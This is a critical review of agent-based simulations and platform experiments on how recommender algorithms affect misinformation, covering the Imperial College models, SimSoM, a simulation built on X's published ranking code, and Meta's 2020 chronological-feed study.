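A series of models from Imperial College London shows how much the meaning of "validated" can vary. The first, *Can We Stop Fake News?* (Gausen, Luk and Guo, 2021), has no recommender. It simulates 10,000 users who can believe a story, deny it, or stop believing it. Believers try to convince their contacts of the story, and deniers try to dissuade theirs.

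The researchers adjusted four probabilities until the simulated share of users spreading a story followed the real curve on Twitter. They did this separately for a false story that China had stolen the coronavirus from Canada to make a weapon, a true story explaining what COVID-19 is, and an older rumour about Sarah Palin's divorce. The typical error, as a fraction of the real curve's range, was 0.16 for the false COVID-19 story, 0.07 for the true one and 0.17 for the Palin rumour. They regard a model as valid if this figure is below 0.2.

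But they had chosen the probabilities to minimise this same error on the same curves. The threshold is also easy to pass when sharing comes in a short burst. Suppose people share a story at a constant rate for 4 hours out of 100 and not at all otherwise. A flat line at the average would have an error of √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196 and count as valid, although it misses the burst.

The researchers then added three countermeasures. Inoculation warns people about misinformation in advance, accuracy prompts remind them to think about whether a post is true, and the third measure blocks an account after three complaints. For the first two, they took the size of the effect on an individual from experiments with people. The table shows the change in the share of users spreading each story:

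| Countermeasure | False story, average | False story, peak | True story, average | True story, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | −36% | −8% | −12% | −2% |
| Accuracy prompts | −26% | −2% | −5% | +18% |
| Blocking accounts | −33% | +11% | −25% | −12% |

Gausen and colleagues conclude that inoculation and accuracy prompts are the best options because they limit the spread of the false story while doing less harm to the true one. The averages support this, but the results cover only one story of each kind and ten runs per scenario. The two increases at the peak, of 11% and 18%, are hard to explain except as chance, and if chance can move a peak that much, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. The researchers present the model as a way to compare policies, not to make exact predictions.

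Their second model, from 2022, added a recommender. It compared how four feeds affected misinformation and polarisation. One showed the newest posts first, one favoured posts by users with similar beliefs, one favoured popular posts, and one was random. In *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, Gausen, Guo and Luk later gave the model's error as 0.25 for the spread of a single tweet, so it was not valid by the 2021 threshold.

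That later paper, from 2024, tried to infer from real retweets how much weight Twitter's recommender gave to recency, shared belief, popularity and chance, rather than comparing four invented feeds. The researchers collected 50 tweets on each of three trending topics in February 2023. For each tweet, they first estimated how likely users were to reshare it or permanently reject it. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for the four weights that best reproduced the speed of retweeting across all 50 tweets. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes them and makes small random changes.

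| Topic | Retweets | Error | Main weights found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in Turkey | 6,780 | 0.054 | Belief 50%, popularity 43% |
| Brit Awards | 838 | 0.085 | Random about 50%, popularity about 35%, belief just over 10% |
| Balloon incident | 924 | 0.051 | Belief 50% |

The errors are far lower than the 2022 model's 0.25. Gausen and colleagues conclude that the recommender weighted the signals differently for different topics and gave little weight to recency for any of them. The dataset doesn't record which tweets were true, so the study has no findings about misinformation.

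Several problems give reason to doubt that the weights describe Twitter's algorithm. The researchers measured the error on the same tweets they had used for fitting. They also gave each tweet its own resharing and rejection probabilities, although the average Brit Awards tweet had only 17 retweets. Finally, the model reproduced the total number of retweets to within a computer's rounding error. Random simulations don't match a total that closely unless the calibration or scaling builds it in, so this agreement is not evidence for the model.

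The weight on chance is the clearest sign that a fitted weight may not measure what its name suggests. Twitter is unlikely to have picked half of its posts about the Brit Awards at random. More probably, the random signal absorbed whatever the other three could not explain, such as retweets by people who found the tweets through search or because they were watching the show. The weight on belief could also reflect something other than belief. Generating artificial retweets with known weights would test whether the procedure can recover them. Gausen and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept that is not mature enough for audits or regulation.

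### Measured parts and assumed parts

Calibrated models usually combine measured parts with guesses. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) make the two easy to tell apart in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. Their model, SimSoM, simulates ordinary users and "bad actors" who spread worthless content through fake accounts. Verdolotti and colleagues later extended it.

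| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Who follows whom | 10,006 real accounts in Twitter data from June 2017 |
| Half of all actions are new posts, half reshares | Average for English-language tweets |
| Feed of 15 recent posts | Empirical data |
| Quality of ordinary users' posts | Fitted to data |
| Loss of interest as posts age | Data on engagement with online news |
| Appeal of ordinary users' posts | Chosen so that a few posts go viral, as in real data |
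| Bad actors add 5% to the number of accounts | Rough estimate of the number of bots on Twitter |
| How many users follow bad actors, how appealing their posts are, how heavily they post | Assumed, and varied between runs |

The last row contains all the tactics that the study compares. Getting users to follow fake accounts, which the researchers call infiltration, did the most damage. When each ordinary user had a 10% chance of following each bad actor, the average quality of what users saw fell to less than half of its level without bad actors. Making all the bad actors' posts irresistible reduced quality to about 70% of that level, and boosting their apparent engagement 64-fold reduced it slightly further. Targeting influential accounts did less harm overall than winning followers at random, because the worthless posts were concentrated in a few feeds.

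The ranking of tactics depends on the ranges tested. With 500 bad actors, a 10% chance of following each one means that the average user follows 50 of them, in addition to about 180 ordinary accounts. Truong and colleagues tested the other two tactics at 1% infiltration, or about five bad actors per user. To say which tactic is worst in reality, they would need to know how many fake accounts people follow. Their network can't show this because its makers had removed likely bots. The real follower network makes the simulation more realistic in a way that affects how content spreads, but the settings for bad actors are still assumptions.

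### The old recommender is already in the data

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024), in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, study feeds that maximise engagement. In the 2023 preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, they explain a problem that affects almost every model fitted to a platform's records. Twitter's recommender had already learned what each user liked, and may never have shown them posts from some of the accounts they followed. A simulation that uses the list of who follows whom can therefore misrepresent what people saw. They instead used a network of who had retweeted or quoted whom, as a better guide to what people had seen.

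The retweet network reflects both what users like and what Twitter showed them. Any recommender tested on it, even a chronological one, therefore starts from connections that Twitter's old recommender helped to create.

Chavalarias and colleagues fitted their model to French political tweets from autumn 2021. They used the data to set users' political opinions, how far an opinion moves after the user shares someone else's message, how often people post, and how much more readily they read negative messages than other messages. The data did not determine two parameters that control when users unfollow each other, so the researchers chose reasonable values and report that the results do not depend on the exact choice.

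In the simulation, a machine-learning model ranks the posts in each user's feed by how likely the user is to share them. These feeds overexposed users to negative content, by up to 300% in some cases, and made opinions more polarised. Toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population.

The researchers write that feeds of this kind "necessarily" have such effects, but that is true at most within the model, where a rule makes users pay more attention to negative posts. Fitting the strength of this preference to data is better than guessing it. However, if the estimate relies on what people did on Twitter, where the ranking may already have favoured negative posts, it could include some of the effect of Twitter's ranking as well as users' own preference. The result is also about negativity, so it applies to misinformation only to the extent that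 false posts are more negative than true ones.

### Different causes, same curve

In the example of the ten false posts, the modeller knew that 50 users had seen each one. Real modellers rarely know this, and without it they cannot tell these two platforms apart:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see each post | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that a viewer shares it | 4% | 2% |
| Expected shares per post | 2 | 2 |
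| Chance that a post gets no shares | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Expected shares if no post may reach more than 50 users | 2 | 1 |

Suppose false posts reach twice as many people on simulated platform B as on platform A, but each person on B is half as likely to share them. The expected number of shares is the same on both platforms, and the proportion of ignored posts is almost the same. Yet capping reach at platform A's level would halve sharing on platform B and have no effect on platform A. A researcher who fits a model to share counts could therefore recommend or reject the cap, depending on which of the two equally good fits the parameter search found.

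Whole explanations can be interchangeable in the same way. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an early version of SimSoM. On Facebook, true and false news stories had almost identical popularity curves. An earlier paper from the same group examined whether too much information and too little attention could explain this, but the group retracted it after finding an error in the analysis. The model could not in fact produce equal curves without fake accounts.

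The 2019 version adds fake accounts. If they have few followers and their posts are only slightly more appealing than other people's, true and false content become equally popular. If they have more followers or more appealing posts, false content spreads further than true content, as another research team had found on Twitter. Lou and colleagues see the model's ability to reproduce such a broad range of scenarios as a strength. But because the model can match either finding, neither finding tests whether fake accounts are the cause.

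Different models can match the same data. *Toxic behaviour facilitates echo chamber formation* describes a simulation of attitudes to science that fits data from Facebook very well, as does a separate model by Valensise and colleagues. The first simulation also fits data from Reddit and Gab, but only if the researchers select its most extreme runs. Selecting runs after seeing the data makes a good fit much easier to get, since even a poor model will occasionally match the data if someone runs it often enough. Verdolotti and colleagues also show the closest of their 50 runs, but they show it beside the spread of all 50, so readers can judge how typical it is.

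In practice, researchers can keep every setting that fits about equally well, rather than only the best, and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them. For the two platforms above, the conclusion wouldn't hold, and an honest researcher would report that the effect of a cap is unknown until someone finds out how many people saw the posts.

### What the available data leave out

The most important missing data are records of exposure. Truong and colleagues note that platform data have let researchers measure who reshared a post, but not who saw it. They estimate that about ten times as many people see a post as reshare it, but this figure comes from their simulation.

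Puri and colleagues assumed that everyone sees every post from the accounts they are connected to, so their model treats each post a user did not retweet as one the user rejected. Their data contain 130,432 retweets out of 35.3 million opportunities, a rate of 0.37%. If users saw only a tenth of those posts, the rate per view would be 3.7%. The researchers also tripled all the sharing probabilities, which brought the number of reshares close to the real number. They say this corrects for the simulated network being smaller than the real one, but tripling the probabilities could also compensate for almost any other error in exposure.

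Labels are also incomplete. VaccinItaly rates posts by the reliability of the websites they link to, so it has the limits of any source-level label. The 2021 model by Gausen and colleagues used claim-level labels, which cover few stories. A model can therefore closely fit the spread of all posts even though its account of false posts rests on a small and unusual part of the data.

Of the 22 misinformation models in the survey by Liew and colleagues that were checked in some way against real data, ten used data from Twitter. Three used Facebook, two Instagram and one YouTube, although all three have several times more users than Twitter. Researchers favored Twitter because its posts are mostly text and its data used to be free. Parameters fitted to Twitter data may not suit a platform where people watch videos from strangers.

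Even tweets have become harder to use as data. Gausen and colleagues report that X has ended the academic access through which many researchers collected them. Puri and colleagues bought their data from Brandwatch, a commercial supplier whose terms bar them from sharing the raw data, so other researchers can't easily refit the model.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main legal attempt to improve access to platform data. Article 40 gives researchers two routes. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public on a platform, which Gausen and colleagues mention as a possible replacement for the old academic access. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study risks in the EU. Even public data has been difficult to get from X, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million,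 partly for obstructing researchers' access. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) explains that Article 35 of the Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce foreseeable risks to society, if necessary by changing their recommenders.

The route to non-public data matters more for calibration because it could provide exposure logs, which record who saw what. A modeller could use these logs to tell platform A from platform B immediately. The logs would still reflect the old recommender's influence, because it chose which posts users saw. To learn how users respond to posts that recommender would not have shown them, researchers need a platform to vary part of the ranking at random.

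## What does a simulation built on X's published ranking code show?

Gausen and colleagues had to infer the weights in Twitter's recommender from retweets. In March 2023, a month after they collected their tweets, Twitter published much of its ranking code, including the weights. Pan Li and Shuang Gao built a simulation on that code for *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, released in September 2026. They rebuilt the part of the system that scores tweets, then changed only the formula that combines predicted reactions into a score.

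They conclude that the formula favours low-credibility sources, and that this could be fixed by holding back posts expected to draw few replies but not by changing the weights. Their preferred rule does demote posts that depend on likes and retweets. But much of its reported effect on exposure seems to come from how the simulation converts scores into exposure.

### How likes can stand in for replies

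For the three most familiar reactions, the 2023 formula is

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like)

where P is the predicted probability of each reaction. A 54% chance of a like adds 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 to the score, and so does a 2% chance of a reply (13.5 × 0.02 = 0.27). A tweet that nobody is likely to answer can therefore make up the difference with likes. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, because likes and replies trade at a fixed rate of 27 to 1 however few replies the system expects. They prove that a rule has fixed rates only if it ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum.

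They argue that the substitution matters because the reactions involve different kinds of thinking. They class likes and retweets as fast, since each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow, since the user has to read and write something. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility tweets and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. A formula that accepts likes and retweets in place of replies should therefore help low-credibility tweets.

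The weights limit how much likes and retweets can raise a tweet's score. A tweet that every viewer was certain to like and retweet would get 1.5 points for those reactions, the same as for an 11% chance of a reply. In the simulation, the average predictions for these matched tweets imply that replies and quotes supply more than 85% of the score. Their share may be lower on the real platform. Dividing the average reaction counts in Li and Gao's data by the average number of views gives reaction rates at which likes and retweets would supply about 35% of the score.

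### Three gates

Li and Gao propose rules under which likes and retweets count for less when the system expects few replies. Write *slow* for the weighted sum of predicted replies and quotes, and *fast* for the weighted sum of predicted likes and retweets. X's formula is slow + fast. The alternatives are:

```
multiplicative:    slow × (1 + α × fast)
ratio correction:  (slow + fast) / (1 + α × fast / slow)
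threshold:         (slow + fast) / (1 + e^(−(slow − θ) / scale))
```

The main tests use α = 1, θ = 1 and a scale of 0.5. Under the threshold rule, a tweet whose slow score equals θ keeps half of its original score. A tweet with no expected replies or quotes keeps 12%, and one with a slow score far above θ keeps nearly all of it.

The table compares two invented tweets that X's formula scores equally. Tweet A has a 12% chance of a reply, 10% of a retweet and 20% of a like. Tweet B has a 4% chance of a reply, 80% of a retweet and 96% of a like.

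| Rule | Tweet A | Tweet B |
|---|---|---|
| X's formula | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Multiplicative | 1.94 | 1.23 |
| Ratio correction | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Threshold | 1.41 | 0.52 |

### From a score to simulated reactions

The data are 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election, posted from May to November 2024. Li and Gao could label only 2.2% of them, using lists of unreliable and mainstream news sites, so the labels are source-level. Using about a million of the tweets, they trained a neural network of the same type as X's. X's ranker used several thousand inputs, while theirs uses 18, which describe the author, the tweet and the time of posting. None describes the viewer, so each tweet gets the same score for every viewer.

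The simulation then handles each tweet separately:

1. It divides the tweet's score by the median score and multiplies by 100.9 to get the number of exposures. A tweet with twice the median score gets about 202.
2. It decides at random whether the tweet gets any response, with a probability of 0.216.
3. If so, it draws the number of replies, retweets, likes and quotes. The expected number of each is the number of exposures times the predicted probability of that reaction.
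4. It spreads the reactions over 24 hours, with most of them soon after posting.

A third number, 0.318, controls how unevenly reactions are distributed in step 3. If each exposure has a 5% chance of producing a reply, the tweet with 202 exposures gets ten replies on average when it gets any response, with a standard deviation of about 18. Li and Gao calibrated the three numbers to the share of tweets without replies, the average number of replies among the rest, and the variance of those counts after dropping the largest 5%. They did this once, under X's formula, and used the same values for every other rule.

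An exposure in this model is not equivalent to a view, because the network gives the average matched tweet a reply probability of more than 20%, while the real tweets drew about two replies per thousand views.

### Credible sources were already ahead

Li and Gao ran each rule 100 times on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility tweets. They define the credibility gap as the average for low-credibility tweets minus the average for high-credibility ones. The table shows how much the gap changed relative to X's formula, in exposures per tweet and in reactions per tweet:

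| Rule | Change in exposure gap | Change in reactions gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −37.8 | −8.6 |
| Multiplicative | −16.1 | −3.8 |
| Ratio correction | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| X's formula with half the weight on replies | +1.5 | +0.5 |

All the changes are statistically significant. The gap was negative to begin with, meaning that high-credibility tweets already had the lead, and all three gates made it more negative, so that lead grew. Li and Gao's report that the gates narrow the gap is therefore misleading. High-credibility tweets also led in a separate set of 18,884 labelled tweets, where they received 78% of simulated exposure under X's formula.

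Li and Gao acknowledge that low-credibility tweets don't necessarily get more engagement overall, but claim that these tweets get more exposure than they would if the formula required replies. This claim about the formula is coherent, but it cannot explain why misinformation spreads further than true news, because the unreliable sources in these data did not spread further.

The study also tested 2,083 ways of dividing the weights among the four reactions. With 74.3% of them, low-credibility tweets caught up a little, which the study calls widening the gap. Only 1.0% had at least half the effect of the threshold rule. The most effective division had 74.6% of that rule's effect, but it put all the weight on quotes and so produced a very different feed.

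Li and Gao conclude that a platform cannot get a useful reduction from new weights without changing its ranking too much. Their conclusion depends on how much change is acceptable. Among weightings whose ranking correlated at least 0.95 with the original, the best achieved 24.3% of the threshold rule's effect. With a minimum correlation of 0.90, the best achieved 64.0%, which a platform might well consider useful.

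To show what a platform would gain from the threshold rule, they held total exposure fixed and raised θ in steps:

| θ | Change in low-credibility share | Change in high-credibility share | Approximate low-credibility share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.9% | +2.3% | 43% |
| 1.0 | −5.0% | +3.9% | 42% |
| 1.5 | −7.0% | +5.5% | 41% |
| 2.0 | −8.1% | +6.4% | 40% |
| 2.2 | −8.2% | +6.5% | 40% |

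The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other two if the shares add up to 100%. This puts the low-credibility share at about 44% before the change. The strictest setting therefore moves about four percentage points of exposure from unreliable to reliable sources. This benefit is modest but may be worthwhile, since the change needs no fact-checking.

### Reordering tweets or stretching their scores?

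A feed shows posts in order of score, so only the order matters. In this simulation, exposure is proportional to the score itself, which means a rule can change exposure without changing the order.

Suppose two low-credibility tweets have scores of 1 and 2, and two high-credibility tweets have scores of 2 and 4. If each tweet gets exposure in proportion to its score, and a tweet with the median score gets 100 exposures, the low-credibility tweets average 75 and the high-credibility ones 150. Squaring every score keeps the order the same but changes the averages to 62.5 and 250. The gap (low minus high) goes from −75 to −187.5, and the low-credibility share of exposure falls from 33% to 20%. If credible sources start ahead, any rule that spreads scores further apart will tend to look like a remedy.

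Several of Li and Gao's own results suggest that such stretching accounts for much of the effect:

- They built a placebo gate that holds back tweets with few expected likes and retweets, the opposite of what the theory recommends. Its effect on the exposure gap was 12.1 smaller than the threshold rule's. Measured against the main result of 37.8, the placebo still had about two-thirds of the effect.
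- The multiplicative rule moved 43.1% of low-credibility tweets and 44.2% of high-credibility tweets down the ranking, so it did not demote unreliable sources more often. It still changed the exposure gap by 16.1. As α rose from 0.25 to 8, which lets likes and retweets count for more, the change grew from 6.4 to 56.0.
- With α = 1, the ratio correction simplifies to the slow score alone, because (slow + fast) / (1 + fast/slow) = slow. It is therefore the same as setting the weights on likes and retweets to zero. Li and Gao tested that too, as one of their re-weightings, and found that it achieved only 6.9% of the threshold rule's effect. They count one rule both as a gate that works and as a re-weighting that barely does.

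In the simulation, removing likes and retweets from the score reduced the advantage very little. This suggests that the main problem is not likes and retweets standing in for replies, because removing them would then have eliminated most of the advantage.

The threshold rule also changes the order of tweets. It moved down 52.8% of low-credibility tweets, compared with 38.6% of high-credibility ones. The more of a tweet's score came from likes and retweets, the further it fell, and this held within each group. Low-credibility tweets made up 61% of the quarter that fell furthest and 44% of the quarter that fell least. This is good evidence that the rule targets the pattern of engagement that Li and Gao describe. They could measure how much the reordering affects exposure by giving each position in the ranking a fixed amount of exposure and rerunning the comparison.

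The gate might have little effect on what users see. The highest-scoring 10% of tweets were the same with and without it, as were at least 98% of the top 20%. Li and Gao cite this as a reason the gate would not reduce a platform's engagement. But X's 2023 system chose from about 1,500 candidates per request, so the top 10% would be about 150 posts, and few users scroll that far. If the candidates for a real feed resembled these tweets, most people would notice no difference, good or bad.

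The same caution applies to the reported gain in engagement. Expected engagement per exposure rose by 17% with θ = 1 and by 41% with θ = 2.2, but these figures come from the network's own predictions, not from observed behaviour. The gate concentrates exposure on tweets with high predicted engagement, so an increase in expected engagement is almost automatic.

The findings, including the link between score and exposure, held in all 46 of Li and Gao's robustness checks. The checks varied the neural network, its training data, the period, and the division into fast and slow reactions.

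### How well does the simulation match real tweets?

| Measure | Real tweets | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average replies | 8.20 | 8.88 |
| Average total reactions | 17.89 | 15.98 |
| Replies as a share of reactions | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Hours until replies peak | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Low-credibility share of exposure | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of exposure going to the top tenth of tweets | 98.1% | 82.5% |

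Li and Gao validate the simulation on the first four measures and find no statistically significant difference on any of them. The calibration nearly guarantees a match for average replies. It sets the chance that a tweet gets any replies to the real share, about 0.216, and the average number of replies to those tweets to the real average, about 38. The product is 8.2, which is the figure the simulation is then supposed to reproduce.

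The tests were also too weak to show a close match. The published statistics imply that the simulated average could have been wrong by about three replies, more than a third of the real figure, without the difference being statistically significant. Li and Gao also tried four versions of the model and kept the one that best fitted the distributions of reply counts and reply shares, so a match on those distributions is calibration rather than validation.

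The comparison with recorded views is better evidence, because Li and Gao did not use X's view counts for calibration. Among the 18,884 labelled tweets, all held out of training, the average low-credibility tweet got 33% as many views as the average high-credibility one. In the simulation, it got 37% as many exposures. Real exposure is more concentrated than simulated exposure, but the simulation approximately matches the size of high-credibility tweets' lead.

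This match supports the experiment's starting point more than its result. The network's inputs include the author's number of followers, and mainstream outlets with large followings would get more views under almost any formula. A match under X's formula doesn't show that the simulation would correctly predict exposure under a different one.

### Simulated users with nothing to do

Li and Gao describe their program as an agent-based simulator with 50,000 users sampled from the real authors. They repeated the main test with 25,000 and 100,000 users and got identical results to the last digit. They explain that the simulation calculates each tweet's reactions from that tweet's own score and predictions. The program samples the users at the start but never uses the sample.

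The study uses a statistical model of how many reactions a tweet gets. It is not an agent-based simulation by this report's definition, because it has no followers, feeds or decisions, and nothing emerges from interaction. This is a legitimate way to compare scoring formulas, and it makes the calculations easy to follow, but it leaves out how tweets spread, since a simulated retweet adds one to a count without showing the tweet to anyone new.

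The omission could matter for this question because low-credibility tweets drew an average of 3.7 retweets, compared with 3.2 for high-credibility tweets with the same total engagement. On a real network those retweets would reach more people, some of whom would retweet in turn. A gate that cut early exposure might reduce the spread of low-credibility tweets more than the simulation suggests, or retweets might carry them to followers regardless of the gate.

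Li and Gao also never retrain the ranker, and they state that their results describe the immediate effect of a change rather than a new equilibrium. Over time, people who post would learn that the platform rewards replies. Li and Gao expect replies to be harder to fake than likes because writing one takes effort, but language models have greatly reduced that effort.

### Unreliable sources and misleading claims

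The labels describe websites, so Li and Gao checked separately whether the gate demotes misleading claims. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled tweets without seeing how credible the linked sources were. The gate moved the misleading tweets down slightly less than the others.

To check whether the language model's ratings had caused this result, they turned to Community Notes, in which X's users attach corrections to posts. They found 851 tweets with notes, and the note writers had rated 805 of them as misleading. These tweets relied less on likes and retweets than similar tweets without a note, so the gate would again demote them slightly less.

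A likely reason is that people reply to false claims to dispute them. A reply takes more effort than a like, but the effort may go into an insult or a correction. 404 Media's 2026 report on a study of the feed, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait*, describes a ranking system that learns what users hate and shows them more of it. Treating every reply as thoughtful would not stop that.

Li and Gao accept the limit and do not present the gate as a misinformation detector. They tested two stronger rules, both specified in advance, and found that neither solved the problem in the way their theory describes. One mostly demoted tweets with little engagement of any kind. The other's effect came from account and text features and was not statistically significant. They conclude that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true.

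To help the rule identify misleading tweets, they trained a text classifier on the 400 rated tweets. They then multiplied the gated score by g^η, where g falls from 1 towards 0 as the classifier rates a tweet as more likely to be misleading, and η sets how much weight the classifier gets. With η = 1, the combined rule demoted misleading tweets but no longer singled out those that depend on likes and retweets. With η = 0.15, it did both. Misleading tweets fell significantly further than others, and the tweets most dependent on likes and retweets kept 97% of their demotion. The exposure gap changed by −38.2, about the same as without the classifier.

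At that setting the classifier lowers scores only slightly, since a tweet with g = 0.5 keeps 0.5^0.15 = 90% of its score. Li and Gao always scored a tweet with a version of the classifier that had not been trained on it, which is good practice, but their sample was small, with 400 tweets about one election. They call the result a proof of concept and estimate that a proper test would need several thousand rated tweets.

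Most tweets in the data don't link to a rated website. When Li and Gao mixed equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled tweets, the unlabelled ones rose slightly on average and made up only 18% of the 10% that fell furthest. In this sample, the gate therefore wouldn't push ordinary conversation far down the ranking.

### What X has published since

The 2023 weights may not be the ones that shaped the 2024 tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the published file had changed once soon after its release, and that platforms often adjust such weights. According to Social Media Today, X then failed to keep the code up to date, although Elon Musk had promised that it would.

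In January 2026, X released a new system that ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The score is still a weighted sum, according to X's documentation and the function reproduced in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*. X has therefore replaced the model completely but kept the additive form that Li and Gao criticise.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X published the working weights later, on 13 August 2026. A walk-through of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. A 2% chance of a reply now counted as much towards a post's score as a 20% chance of a like, down from 54% under the previous weights.

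Li and Gao put the new weights for replies and quotes, both 5.0, into their simulation. The credibility gap changed by +0.8 with a standard error of 0.71, so the change could easily be due to chance. The order of tweets also hardly changed (correlation of 0.995).

This tests only a small part of the 2026 formula. Li and Gao's network predicts four reactions, while the published code has dozens, including the two with weights of 20 and −234. The 2023 version had the same problem. A reply that the author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*, and a report had a weight of roughly −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. If users report posts from unreliable sources more often than other posts, the real formula already penalises those posts in a way that the simulation leaves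 out.

X also adjusts the score after adding it up. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, and boosts some posts from small accounts. For original posts by people who follow each other, the weight on replies rises from 5 to 20. X also makes its predictions for a single viewer, so Li and Gao's threshold would need a different scale. Under the 2023 weights, a slow score of 1 requires a reply probability of about 7%. The real average is two replies per thousand views, so a threshold of θ = 1 would hold back nearly every post.

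Published code does not prove what a platform runs. Musk promised in July 2026 that outside reviewers would check whether the published code matches what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, described the August release as a way for people to audit and criticise the ranking, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

The code also changes quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the version from early December 2026, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708. The weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X had also added labels for posts that fish for replies. According to their description, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of such posts, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was active. If it is, X has already addressed the main weakness of a gate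 that rewards replies.

The same version contains a disabled rule that more closely resembles Li and Gao's idea. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes. In Li and Gao's matched tweets, the averages work out to about 46 reposts per 100 likes for low-credibility sources and 40 for high-credibility ones, so a cut-off at seven would catch much of the election news from both.

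## Do simulated results match audits and experiments on real platforms?

Published code shows how a platform scores posts, but only data from real users can show what people then see and do. Such data can test three predictions from the simulations: ranking by engagement should expose users to more misinformation, a chronological feed should expose them to less, and users' own choices should limit the effect of the ranking.

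The evidence so far is mixed on whether simulated results match those from real platforms. In the best-known experiment on chronological feeds, users given such a feed saw a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook was ranking posts unusually strictly for much of that time. There is stronger evidence that users' choices matter, but most of it concerns partisan content. Most research on X has measured partisanship or anger rather than misinformation.

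### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, a study led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, in collaboration with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the design. The researchers recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds, randomly assigned them to the chronological feed or the usual ranked one, and surveyed them several times. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

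The results below come from the research team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023):

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change under chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change under chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
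| Political content | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources from about 2.6% to 4.4%. The number of such posts that people saw probably rose less, because they used the platform less. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on it than the average US monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent about 21% less time than the ranked group. If both groups scrolled at the same speed, the chronological group saw about a third more untrustworthy posts (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34).

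The result contradicts the prediction about chronological feeds, but not necessarily the mechanism behind it. Most simulations compare a chronological or random feed with a recommender that uses engagement alone, whereas Facebook's ranking also demoted some unreliable sources. Switching to a chronological feed removes both the engagement ranking and the demotions, so the experiment measured their combined effect. A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post often, which would favour untrustworthy sources if they post more than others.

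Some simulations agree with parts of the result. Saeed and colleagues found slightly better content under popularity ranking than under a chronological feed in their simulated Facebook-like network. The fall in uncivil posts fits the model by Chavalarias and colleagues, in which engagement ranking overexposes users to negative content. But the Saeed simulation came out three years after the experiment, so its agreement is not a successful forecast.

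The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months.

A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, which supports diffusion models' emphasis on resharing. It also cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. Guess pointed out that trustworthy sources are even more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. A simulation in which only false posts benefit from resharing would not reproduce these losses of news and knowledge.

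Facebook has also changed its ranking for everyone. It stopped ranking political content by predicted comments and shares, and stopped using popularity predictions for health content. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* considers press reports of the effects consistent with the experimental results. This supports the prediction that engagement ranking raises exposure to unreliable content, but there was no control group because the changes applied to everyone.

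### Sixty-three emergency changes

Meta changed the ranked feed during the 2020 experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered what the control group saw, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

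Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds. Readers unaware of those changes could wrongly infer that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

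A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes affect the size of the result more than its direction. If they cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24%, that share would have been 2.6% / 0.76 = 3.4% without them, and the chronological feed's 4.4% is still about 28% higher. The changes would have had to cut the share by 41% to account for the whole difference.

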